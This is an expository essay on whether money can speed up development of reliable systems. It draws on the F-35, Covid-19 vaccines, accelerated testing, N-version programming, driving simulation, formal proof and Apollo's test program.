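The F-35, an American fighter, is the best-documented example. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how the Pentagon began buying aircraft in 2007, before the design was stable. By 2011 it had bought 90, with 9 percent of the flight test program complete. By 2012 it had bought 121, with 22 percent complete. It planned to buy 289, for $57.8 billion, before developmental flight testing ended.

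The tests kept finding problems. The program office expected to spend about $900 million correcting aircraft from the first four contracts, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 American aircraft, and another $827 million on aircraft from the next six. That estimate of about $1.7 billion later fell. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Estimates F-35 Concurrency Costs Total $1.41B* reports $1.41 billion for twelve production lots.

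These are large sums, but $1.7 billion is only 3 percent of the $57.8 billion. A government might have thought the overlap a bargain if it had delivered working fighters years earlier. The schedule is stronger evidence against the strategy than the repair bill. In 2001 the Pentagon expected the first production aircraft in 2008 and full-rate production in 2012. The first aircraft arrived in 2011, and in 2012 officials set a new date of 2019 for full-rate production. GAO attributes the delays and costs largely to the overlap and to decisions officials made before they knew enough about the design. There was only one F-35 program, so nobody can say how long it would have taken without the overlap.

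GAO also reported a direct measure of reliability, the average flying time before something on the aircraft needed repair. For the Marine Corps version, this rose from half an hour in 2011 to 1.4 hours in 2012. All three versions had improved but were behind plan. Most of these faults were far from catastrophic, and a few test aircraft can quickly find faults this frequent.

The Pentagon is still trying to develop weapons faster, with mixed results. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), major programs take an average of more than 12 years to deliver their first capability. A separate route for rapid projects is supposed to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had technology that wasn't ready. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the Air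 Force approved production of its T-7 training jet in April, two years before most of the developmental testing is due to finish. Some of the T-7's delays occurred because a lack of spare parts and problems with maintenance staff kept test aircraft on the ground, which more money could probably have prevented. Extra engineering analysis, which is harder to speed up, also caused delays.

### Covid-19 vaccines

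The Covid-19 vaccines are the best example of a rushed project that worked. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 11. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

Much of this speed came from spending. The US program, Operation Warp Speed, began with a budget of almost $10 billion and backed six main candidates at once, so a failure would lose money but cause little delay. Three of the six had American authorization by the end of February 2021. Manufacturers expanded their factories and made doses while the trials were running. This was the same kind of overlap as in the F-35 program, but the risk was easier to limit because the maker of a failed vaccine could throw the doses away and would not have to rebuild a fleet.

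Money also let Pfizer and BioNTech observe more people at once. They enrolled about 43,500, gave half of them a placebo, and planned their final analysis for when 164 participants had fallen ill with Covid-19. They reached 170 cases in under four months. Of these, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, which gives an efficacy of about 95 percent. At the same rate of infection, a trial a tenth of the size would have had about 17 cases by then and would have needed roughly ten times as long to reach 170.

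Some of the work still had to be done in sequence. The two doses had to be three weeks apart, and regulators wanted at least half the participants to have been followed for two months after the second. A bigger trial couldn't shorten either wait. Scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and the messenger RNA technology that Pfizer and Moderna used, so much of the sequential work was finished before 2020. The virus was also spreading fast enough for cases to accumulate quickly.

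Rare side effects were harder to identify. Johnson & Johnson tested its single-dose vaccine in a trial of about 44,000 people, half of whom received the vaccine. One vaccine recipient developed an unusual blood clot in the brain. The company paused the trial in October 2020, but investigators couldn't tell whether the vaccine was responsible, and regulators authorized it in February 2021. By April 13, about 6.8 million Americans had received the vaccine and doctors had reported six cases of such clots combined with a low platelet count, so the authorities recommended pausing its use. Later data indicated a rate of about 3.2 cases per million doses.

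At that rate, the 22,000 people who received the vaccine in the trial would have had 0.07 cases on average. A trial would need more than 900,000 vaccinated volunteers, over forty times as many, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines was a similar case. It was most common in teenage boys, with about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine at ages 16 and 17, but the original trial included few boys that young.

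The clots usually developed within about two weeks of the injection, so finding the pattern required more recipients rather than years of waiting. Doctors recognized it after some six weeks of public use, when about 300 times as many people had received the vaccine as in the trial. Those people took it before anyone knew about the risk.

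## Substitutes for field experience: stress tests, simulation, redundancy and proof

Developers who can't get enough field experience, or don't want to put the public at risk to get it, can use substitutes. They can heat hardware so that it ages faster, run several versions of a program and use the majority result to correct individual errors, simulate rare dangers, and prove mathematically that code meets its specification. Spending money on any of these methods produces evidence or reliability faster than time in service would, provided certain assumptions hold.

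### Stress tests

Electronic parts fail partly because of slow physical and chemical changes, and heat speeds many of these up. In an accelerated life test, a maker runs parts at a high temperature for weeks to estimate how they will last over years of normal use. The conversion comes from a rule that the chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed for reaction rates in 1889:

AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

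AF is the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents. Eₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the failure process responds to heat. The constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvins.

Suppose the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, and the part runs at 55 degrees Celsius in service and 125 degrees in the test. Eₐ/k is about 8,123, and the difference between the two fractions is about 0.000536. Their product is 4.35, so the acceleration factor is e^4.35, or about 78. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore represents almost nine years of use. If 231 chips all survive the test, the maker has the equivalent of about 18 million failure-free hours, enough to claim with 95 percent confidence that the chips fail at most once in six million hours. A maker who wants a stronger claim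 in the same six weeks can buy more chips and ovens.

The calculation assumes that the maker knows which process will cause the failures and how much heat speeds it up. If the activation energy were really 0.5 electronvolts, the factor would be 22, and the test would represent only two and a half years. A heat test also reveals little about failures caused by vibration, and too much heat can cause failures that would never happen in service.

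Disk makers base their reliability ratings partly on accelerated tests, and replacement records from the field provide a check on those ratings. In *Disk failures in the real world* (2007), Bianca Schroeder and Garth Gibson studied about 100,000 drives at large computing sites. The makers' ratings implied that at most 0.88 percent would fail each year, but the sites commonly replaced 2 to 4 percent a year, and one system reached 13 percent. These figures overstate the failure rate because customers sometimes replace drives that still work, but the gap is large.

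Software has no equivalent of the heat used to age hardware quickly in tests. Overloading a program can reveal faults that appear under heavy load, but no formula converts an hour of overload into hours of ordinary use. Testers can also multiply exposure by feeding in realistic inputs faster than they would arrive in service, but Butler and Finelli showed that this helps mainly with systems that act rarely.

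### Several versions of the same program

Redundancy works well for hardware. Suppose three units do the same job and the system takes a majority vote. If each unit fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is:

3p² − 2p³

For small p, this is about 3p², so three units that each fail once in a million uses would fail as a group about three times in a trillion. If the same were true of software, a developer could test each version to a modest level of reliability in a reasonable time, then calculate the much higher reliability of the group. N-version programming tries to achieve this by having separate teams write programs to the same specification.

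*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same one million inputs, chosen to resemble real use.

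The average version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, and six never failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. They actually failed together on 1,255. Programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, even if they had never met.

Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avižienis and his former students, objected that this was a small class project with no strict development process. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which programmers wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

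Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that two different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, which is enough to defeat a vote. They found no evidence that the Los Angeles experiment had tested for such failures. They also pointed out that one of their programmers, who had more than ten years of professional experience, had made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as those of a student with no professional experience. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA then reported a similar analysis of 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

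Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this argument, but their data also show that voting helps. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for the average single version. That is a 17-fold improvement, or slightly more than one nine. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1.5 in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of almost 30.

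Writing three versions of a program used to cost about three times as much as writing one, which kept the method rare. AI has made extra versions cheap, and researchers have started repeating the old experiments. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 AI models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

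Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad version accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173, so voting did little for a developer who could already spot and discard the worst program. Many of the remaining failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification asked whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of the AI systems checked the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Versions from different companies and in different languages shared this mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

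Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of simpler programs, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested 12 AI models on 224 programming-contest problems. Combining five versions raised the share of fully correct answers from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected from independent failures. When all the versions came from the same model, combining them achieved less than 30 percent of the gain expected from independent failures. A developer therefore gains more from using different models than from asking one model repeatedly, but paying for more versions doesn't by itself make their failures independent.

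Experiments also can't establish independence at the level aircraft need. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Someone who tested the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure and might conclude that the versions were independent. The calculated failure rate would then be hundreds of times too low.

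### Simulating rare dangers

Simulation lets a developer test a self-driving car in dangerous traffic without endangering anyone, and thousands of computers can run these tests at once. But if the simulator copies ordinary traffic, most of the computing time goes to miles in which nothing happens.

Importance sampling solves this by making dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000. The tester makes this happen on one simulated trip in ten, which is 10,000 times as often, and counts each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. If the car crashes on 50 of 1,000 simulated trips, the estimated rate in normal traffic is (50/10,000)/1,000, or five crashes per million trips. A thousand ordinary trips would probably have included no such encounter.

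In general, if P(x) is the probability of a trip x in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, each crash gets a weight of P(x)/q(x). Averaging these weights over all the simulated trips, counting trips without a crash as zero, gives the correct crash rate on average. Choosing q well is difficult because real traffic involves many vehicles, each able to do many things at every moment. Engineers have long used a simpler version of the method, based on encounters between two aircraft, to evaluate collision alarms.

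In the 2023 *Nature* paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained an AI system to control the other cars in the simulation. These cars drove normally except at moments the system selected, when one of them would make a dangerous move. Training such a system is usually very hard because almost nothing it observes is relevant to crashes. Feng and colleagues discarded the uneventful moments, more than 99 percent of the total in one of their experiments, and trained the system on the rest.

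In ordinary simulated traffic on a two-lane highway, about one 400-meter test in six million ended in a crash, and estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took 190 million tests. With the trained traffic, about one test in 300 ended in a crash, and the same precision took an average of 91,000 tests, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues claimed speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

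When the fast method was checked against the slow one, it gave the same crash rates. But both methods used the same model of traffic, so the comparison couldn't show whether those rates were right for real roads. That depends on whether simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes as often as real ones.

A model can fit ordinary driving very well and still get the crash rate badly wrong. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of how drivers speed up and slow down, both fitted to recordings of real traffic. One assumed that unusual behavior follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, which makes extreme actions almost impossible. It produced no crashes in 35.3 million simulated miles of human driving, although the real rate of about two per million miles implies about 70.

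The other model used a distribution with a heavier tail, which makes extremes such as sudden braking much more likely. It gave 3.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.3 for self-driving cars, against a real rate of 0.6 to 1.0 for self-driving cars. Chen and colleagues call these rates consistent with reality because the differences weren't statistically significant. But the figure for human drivers was about 55 percent too high, and a test that can't distinguish a difference that large from chance is weak. The result is good enough to rule out the bell curve, but not to show whether a new car is 20 percent safer than a human driver.

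Other researchers adjust the simulation until it matches crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a driving test whose designers tuned the frequency of various human errors to reproduce the real mix of crash types. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a close match with the mix of crashes in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Because of that tuning, the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. It also concerns crashes among human drivers, and a self-driving car may fail in ways that they don't, such as misreading a camera image.

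The wider research has the same gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Although 94 percent reported some kind of measurement or validation, only 61 used more than one family of measures, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. A more realistic camera image doesn't necessarily make test results more accurate. Some of the studies found that failures in simulation only partly carried over to physical vehicles, and that different simulators gave different results for the same driving system.

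Simulation may be more trustworthy as a way to get more out of real driving than as a replacement for it. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes a method in which engineers recreate real driving scenes in a simulator and compare the results. If the real and simulated results rise and fall together, the engineers can simulate many more scenes and use the real ones to correct the average. In one test at intersections, 138 real scenes gave as precise an estimate as 807 would have without the simulator. The test measured the closest distance to another vehicle, which every scene provides, but crashes are so rare that engineers would have few real ones to pair with simulated ones.

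### Proving that software is correct

A formal proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, whereas testing examines only some of them. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and prove that the code always satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. A proof can, in principle, eliminate faults that would take thousands of years to appear in service.

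A proof that a program is correct applies to a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. CompCert, for example, is a compiler that translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France proved that these instructions do what the original code specifies. The proof relies on models of C and of the processor's instructions, and early versions didn't cover every stage of the translation.

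Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert along with ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. They found some errors in CompCert's unproved first stage, but none in its proved middle stages, where other compilers had many bugs, even after about six years of processor time.

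They did find one problem in the model of the processor. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof didn't rule this out because the processor model omitted the size limit. Another program, the assembler, rejected the faulty instructions, so the error did no harm. This is strong evidence that proof can remove faults from the part of a system it covers. The remaining errors were in unproved parts or in the model itself.

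Proof has taken a lot of work. A team in Australia completed a proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 8,700 lines of C. It took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, compared with about two to design and write the program. That is roughly half a working day of proof for each line of code. The original proof depended on the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code being correct.

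AI is reducing this cost quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could write programs with machine-checked proofs from thousands of formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. The rate was 44 percent in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, which usually requires more detailed proofs. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Most of these programs were far smaller than seL4.

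AI systems have since worked on larger programs. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how a general-purpose AI model had rewritten zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The model also proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original.

Cheaper proofs could help most when software changes. A proof, like a record of failure-free operation, applies only to the version it covered, so a revision needs a new one. If AI can repair the proof overnight, the developer doesn't have to go months without that assurance after each update. Writing the specification is harder to delegate, because someone has to decide what the system should do. That takes a sentence for a compression library, but nobody has a complete specification of safe driving, or a precise definition of a pedestrian in terms of the pixels in a camera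 image.

A developer can also combine proof with redundancy. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, develops an approach by Littlewood and John Rushby for a complex system with a very simple backup. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and the backup has a 1 percent chance of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 percent of one in 10,000, or one in a million. This calculation is safer than multiplying two failure rates, because a backup with no faults can't fail on the same difficult input as the main system.

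The 1 percent figure is the weak point. Zhao argues that even a proof can't make perfection certain, because the proof software or the specification may contain mistakes. An error in the requirements could also affect both systems, so an assessor who treated doubts about the two as unrelated would be too confident.

### Situations nobody modeled

All of these methods can multiply exposure, but only to situations that someone has thought to include. With importance sampling, a tester can make a one-in-a-million encounter happen every minute, but an encounter that the model gives a probability of zero will never appear. More computing, a longer proof or a hotter test oven won't add the missing situations. In service, a system also meets situations that nobody thought to model.

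A developer can narrow the gap by paying people with different experience to look for missing cases, or outsiders to attack the system. But much of what these people know comes from earlier field experience. Feng and colleagues built their traffic model from recordings of real driving, and chip makers estimate activation energies by studying how earlier chips failed. The substitutes therefore work best for new versions of familiar products.

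## Apollo: high reliability on a deadline

Apollo, the American program to land people on the Moon, was a new kind of project and had a fixed deadline. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, about five months before the deadline.

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Spending peaked in 1966, while engineers were still solving the hardest problems. Apollo took 2.2 percent of federal spending that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives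 a higher figure, 5.3 percent in 1965, but that covers all of NASA. Contractors had 376,700 people on the work in 1965, ten times as many as in 1960, and NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000.

NASA's current Moon program, Artemis, has had less money and more time than Apollo. Dreier (2026) projects in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028, eleven years after the program began. Apollo had cost about $290 billion in the same dollars by its first landing, eight years after Kennedy's speech. This suggests that a government can save a few years by spending a lot more, but the comparison is loose because Artemis engineers started with much more knowledge and their landing date may slip.

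### Testing two units instead of forty

NASA decided against proving statistically that its spacecraft parts were reliable. *Apollo Experience Report* (Levine and McCarty, 1972) explains that this would have required at least 15 to 20 times as many test units, which would have cost too much and taken too long. Testing a few units under exaggerated stress would have been quick, but it wouldn't have shown whether a part could last a whole mission.

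NASA settled on testing two production units of most items. Engineers exposed one to harsher conditions than they expected in flight and put the other through the wear of five rounds of factory testing, a prelaunch checkout and two complete missions. They tested more than two units of engines, switches and some other critical or heavily used items. The command and service modules, which carried the crew to the Moon and back, had to pass more than 700 of these certification tests, and the lunar module, which landed them there, more than 500.

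Two passing units provide almost no statistical evidence of reliability. If n units all pass, the reliability they support at 95 percent confidence is the nth root of 0.05, which is 22 percent for two units. Testing 40 units would have raised that to only 93 percent, far too low for one item among hundreds, so NASA gave up less than it might seem by testing only two.

Apollo's confidence in its hardware came mainly from explaining failures. Managers refused to accept that any failure was random, so engineers had to find the cause, correct it and usually test again. They also had to work out what conditions to test for. One of the lunar module's radio units passed its tests in a near-perfect vacuum, but engineers realized that it would operate in a compartment where a little gas remained. Thin gas can let electricity leak between parts at high voltage. The unit failed when they retested it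 at the higher pressure, and they fixed it by sealing it under pressure. Engineers took several years to settle the vibration requirements, because they revised them as they measured the real vibration on early flights.

This approach depended on short missions. A trip to the Moon and back took less than two weeks, so a tester could run a part through two missions in about a month. Levine and McCarty warned that equipment for missions of up to ten years would be much harder to certify, because nobody had a well-demonstrated way to compress that much time in space into a short test. Even with Apollo's budget, engineers couldn't have solved that problem by 1969.

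### What the tests found

Money also paid for tests of complete spacecraft. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, Low lists 40 parachute drops, 100 impacts of the command module on land and water, and 2,652 hours of lunar module tests in a vacuum chamber at extreme temperatures.

NASA also tested the individual units that would fly, mainly to find manufacturing mistakes. In 11,447 vibration tests of 166 types of component, 5 percent of the components failed. In 3,685 tests of 127 types at high and low temperatures, 10.3 percent failed. That is roughly 950 failures in components that were otherwise ready to install. Low thought that if these failures had happened in flight, NASA would very likely still have been waiting for its first landing.

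These acceptance tests also found design faults that the two-unit tests had missed. Suppose a weak design makes 5 percent of units fail when shaken. A test of two units has about a 10 percent chance of revealing the weakness, but each type of component went through an average of 69 vibration tests, which would have about a 97 percent chance. Levine and McCarty report that certification tests found 68 percent of the design faults discovered in production hardware, and acceptance tests found 30 percent. The remaining 2 percent or so apparently appeared in flight.

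But NASA had spent most of the decade without adequate acceptance tests. Simpkinson's *Testing to Ensure Mission Success* describes a review after the fatal Apollo fire of January 1967, which found that many of the tests were too gentle to reveal bad workmanship and others were missing. NASA then studied 20 other aerospace programs and modeled its new vibration tests on those of Gemini, its previous crewed spacecraft. When the new tests began, more than a quarter of the units of some components failed, as did more than half the units of a few components. Apollo's spending had already peaked by then, so money alone hadn't given NASA adequate tests.

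Simpkinson estimated from failure rates in the tests that the improved program removed about 65 potentially serious failures per flight, though nobody can know how many of those faults would have caused trouble. Each spacecraft still had about eight equipment failures in flight, but none affected the crew's safety or the success of the first six crewed missions.

### Controlling changes and explaining faults

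Low assumed that any change, however simple, voided all previous test and flight experience, much like the statisticians who would restart the count of failure-free hours after a change. NASA therefore set up a board, which Low chaired, to approve significant changes to the spacecraft. Between June 1967 and July 1969 it met 90 times, approved 1,341 changes and rejected 356. It reviewed a small piece of plastic for the astronauts' ballpoint pens in as much technical detail as the new hatch.

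The board rejected few of the changes it reviewed because lower-level reviewers had already removed those that weren't essential for safety. It still approved nearly two a day. By Low's rule, NASA was constantly discarding part of its evidence and had to test again to replace it.

Flights produced more problems. The first five crewed missions had 116 anomalies in total, and engineers usually had about six weeks to deal with those from one mission before the next launch. They had even less time to change the spacecraft, because ground crews loaded its propellants a month before launch, which severely limited further work.

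While Apollo 10 orbited the Moon, the temperature began to swing in one of its fuel cells, which made electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. The swings set off an alarm but did no harm. Engineers still needed to know whether larger swings might disable a fuel cell on the next flight, which was going to land on the Moon.

NASA, the fuel cell's maker and the spacecraft's maker worked on the problem together. They analyzed the system mathematically, measured its responses in experiments and then ran a complete fuel cell to check the results. They found small disturbances, which were often present, could set off the swings if the cell was cool enough and under a heavy enough load. The swings would never grow much larger than on Apollo 10. Engineers then wrote procedures for stopping them.

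Low thought a similar research assignment might have taken a year or more, but this one took weeks. This is some of the best evidence that talent and money can speed up work that must be done in sequence. The engineers still had to analyze the fault before they could check their explanation, but they had experts and test equipment ready for each step. The evidence is limited because the year is only Low's guess, and because this fault was harmless, which made it easier to handle under a deadline than a dangerous one.

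### Flying the whole rocket at once

Rocket engineers traditionally tested one stage at a time. They flew a working first stage with dummy stages on top, and added a working second stage only after the first had flown successfully. Wernher von Braun, who led development of the Saturn V Moon rocket, recalls in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that his team originally expected at least ten flights without a crew and thought the first landing might come on the 17th flight.

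George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's crewed spaceflight in 1963, wanted the first Saturn V to fly with all three stages working and a real spacecraft on top, an approach that became known as all-up testing. His *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963) called for only two or three such flights before astronauts went aboard.

Von Braun thought this sounded reckless but came to consider the reasoning impeccable. Water ballast takes up much less room than the same weight of liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water-filled dummy stages would be shorter than the real one and behave differently in the air. Engineers could build full-size tanks and fill them with hydrogen, but then they might as well burn it and test the engines too.

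The sixth Saturn V carried the first crew to land on the Moon, eleven flights sooner than in the old plan. By 1969 NASA was launching one about every two months, so eleven more flights would have taken almost two years and missed the deadline. This calculation probably overstates the time saved, because a rocket with dummy upper stages could have started flying earlier. All-up testing saved at least several months, according to an estimate in the introduction to a published copy of Mueller's memo.

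Mueller combined steps that engineers had always taken one after another. This saved time partly because the rocket worked. If it had exploded on its first flight, investigators would have had three new stages to examine.

### What the second flight revealed

The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly in November 1967. NASA flew a second uncrewed test, Apollo 6, in April 1968, and several things went wrong. The rocket shook lengthwise about five times a second, a problem engineers call pogo. Pieces came off the adapter that connected the spacecraft to the rocket. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early, and the third stage's engine failed to restart in orbit.

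The engines had run well on the ground. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* describes how engineers eventually found that frost formed on the fuel lines during ground tests and helped keep them from burning through. No frost formed in the vacuum of space, which could explain why the lines failed there. Paying for more ground tests under the same conditions would not have revealed the problem.

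The adapter had also passed its ground tests. NASA had loaded it to 1,273 pounds per inch at the top, but in flight it failed at 727. Investigators first suspected vibration but ruled it out in *Apollo 6, Anomaly Report No. 6*. They then studied the effect of air pressure on badly bonded parts of the adapter's honeycomb panels. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* reports that engineers drilled holes to let the pressure escape, covered more of the adapter with cork to reduce stress from heat, and inspected the bonding on later adapters. They dealt with the pogo by putting helium in the liquid-oxygen system to absorb surges.

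If a fault appears on half of all flights, two test flights have a one-in-four chance of missing it, but ten have only about one chance in a thousand. By flying only two tests, NASA accepted a much greater risk that such a fault would first appear with a crew aboard. Fortunately, the faults that needed repair appeared on Apollo 6, which carried no crew. The next Saturn V, in December 1968, took three astronauts into orbit around the Moon. Engineers had tested the repairs on the ground, but not on another uncrewed flight.

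### The fire and Apollo 13

In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 cabin killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a countdown rehearsal on the ground. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, but the organizations in charge hadn't identified the test as hazardous. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, points out that several earlier fires in pure oxygen had also killed people. So NASA didn't need more flights to learn of the danger. The astronaut Frank Borman, who served on the review board, said that none of them had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft.

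The board recommended keeping the 1969 goal but putting safety ahead of the schedule. The next crew didn't fly until October 1968, 21 months after the fire. NASA used that time to redesign the hatch and improve its acceptance tests. The deaths led to changes that NASA, which was well funded, could have made earlier.

Apollo 13 was the first crewed flight after the six that Simpkinson counted. Its oxygen tanks had heaters with thermostat switches designed for 28 volts, but a change in procedure allowed ground crews to run the heaters at 65. A few days before launch, the switches in one tank fused shut. The heater then overheated the tank and damaged the insulation on the wires inside. On the way to the Moon in April 1970, those wires short-circuited and started a fire. The tank burst and damaged the other oxygen tank. The crew survived by sheltering in the lunar module.

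Low had given the three fuel cells as an example of good design, because any one of them could bring the spacecraft home. But all three needed oxygen from the same two tanks, so they weren't independent. Three people nearly died because of an overlooked voltage, which led to damage during work on the ground. Apollo had the money for a huge test program, but the tests didn't catch the fault.

### How much experience NASA already had

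Apollo's engineers built on earlier work. Bilstein (1996), in *Stages to Saturn*, explains that the deadline made existing hardware especially attractive, although enlarging it often created new problems. Before the first Saturn V, NASA launched ten Saturn I rockets and several Saturn IBs, whose upper stage was an earlier version of the Saturn V's third stage. Mercury and Gemini, the earlier crewed programs, used military missiles that had already made many uncrewed flights.

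Apollo also took people and methods from the missile programs. Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, had run the development of the Minuteman nuclear missile, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. Mueller had worked for a company that advised the Air Force on Minuteman, which used all-up testing before Apollo did. Even all-up testing, which did the most to shorten Apollo's schedule, therefore came from earlier experience.

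NASA could buy some new experience while it built the spacecraft. Some scientists worried that astronauts would sink into the Moon's surface like quicksand. According to Dreier, NASA spent about $12 billion in today's money on 21 robotic missions to the Moon over seven years to photograph it, map it and practice landing. The missions gave engineers information about real conditions without risking a crew.

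Apollo's record fits a mild version of Downer's argument that reliable systems need similar predecessors. Without Gemini and the missile programs, NASA would have known much less about what to test. But it counts against a strong version, because the lunar module had no close predecessor and the first landing came only 20 months after the first Saturn V flight.

### How reliable Apollo was

Early on, officials publicly predicted that half of the ten Saturn I rockets would fail. None did, and Bilstein's book reports that NASA went on to launch 32 Saturns of all types without losing one. This is an impressive record, but it is too short to prove very high reliability:

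| Record | Successes | Reliability supported at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn launches without losing the rocket | 32 of 32 | 91 percent |
| The same, counting Apollo 6 as a failure | 31 of 32 | 86 percent |
| Saturn V launches without losing the rocket | 13 of 13 | 79 percent |
| Crewed Apollo flights that returned the crew alive | 11 of 11 | 76 percent |
| Attempted Moon landings | 6 of 7 | 48 percent |

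These are lower limits, and the true figures may have been much higher. The calculation also treats the rockets as identical, but they differed, and engineers kept improving them. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Apollo 6 reached orbit, so it doesn't count as a lost rocket, but a crew on that flight couldn't have gone to the Moon.

Von Braun's team aimed for 99 percent reliability. They assigned a reliability to each part and multiplied the figures to estimate the whole rocket's reliability. NASA would have needed about 300 launches without a loss to demonstrate 99 percent reliability by flying, at 95 percent confidence.

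Even 99 percent is low by aviation standards, since an airline with 1,000 flights a day would lose ten aircraft a day at that rate. Apollo shows that a rich and capable organization can make a new system work most of the time within a decade. It provides no evidence that money can buy the reliability of an airliner on the same schedule, because the program wasn't required to reach that level and 32 launches were too few to demonstrate it.

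### The risk estimate that NASA abandoned

Jones (2021) reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA once estimated Apollo's chance of success at less than 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the risk analysis.

If each landing had had a 5 percent chance of success, the odds of six or more successes in seven attempts would have been about one in ten million. Luck can't plausibly explain that record, so either the estimate was wrong when it was made or engineers improved the spacecraft enormously afterward.

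*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) argues that the estimate was wrong because analysts, to be safe, had used a pessimistic failure rate for each part of the system instead of an average one, and these errors compound. If a mission depends on 100 parts that each work 99.9 percent of the time, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If a cautious analyst assumes 97 percent for each part, the calculated chance of success falls to just under 5 percent.

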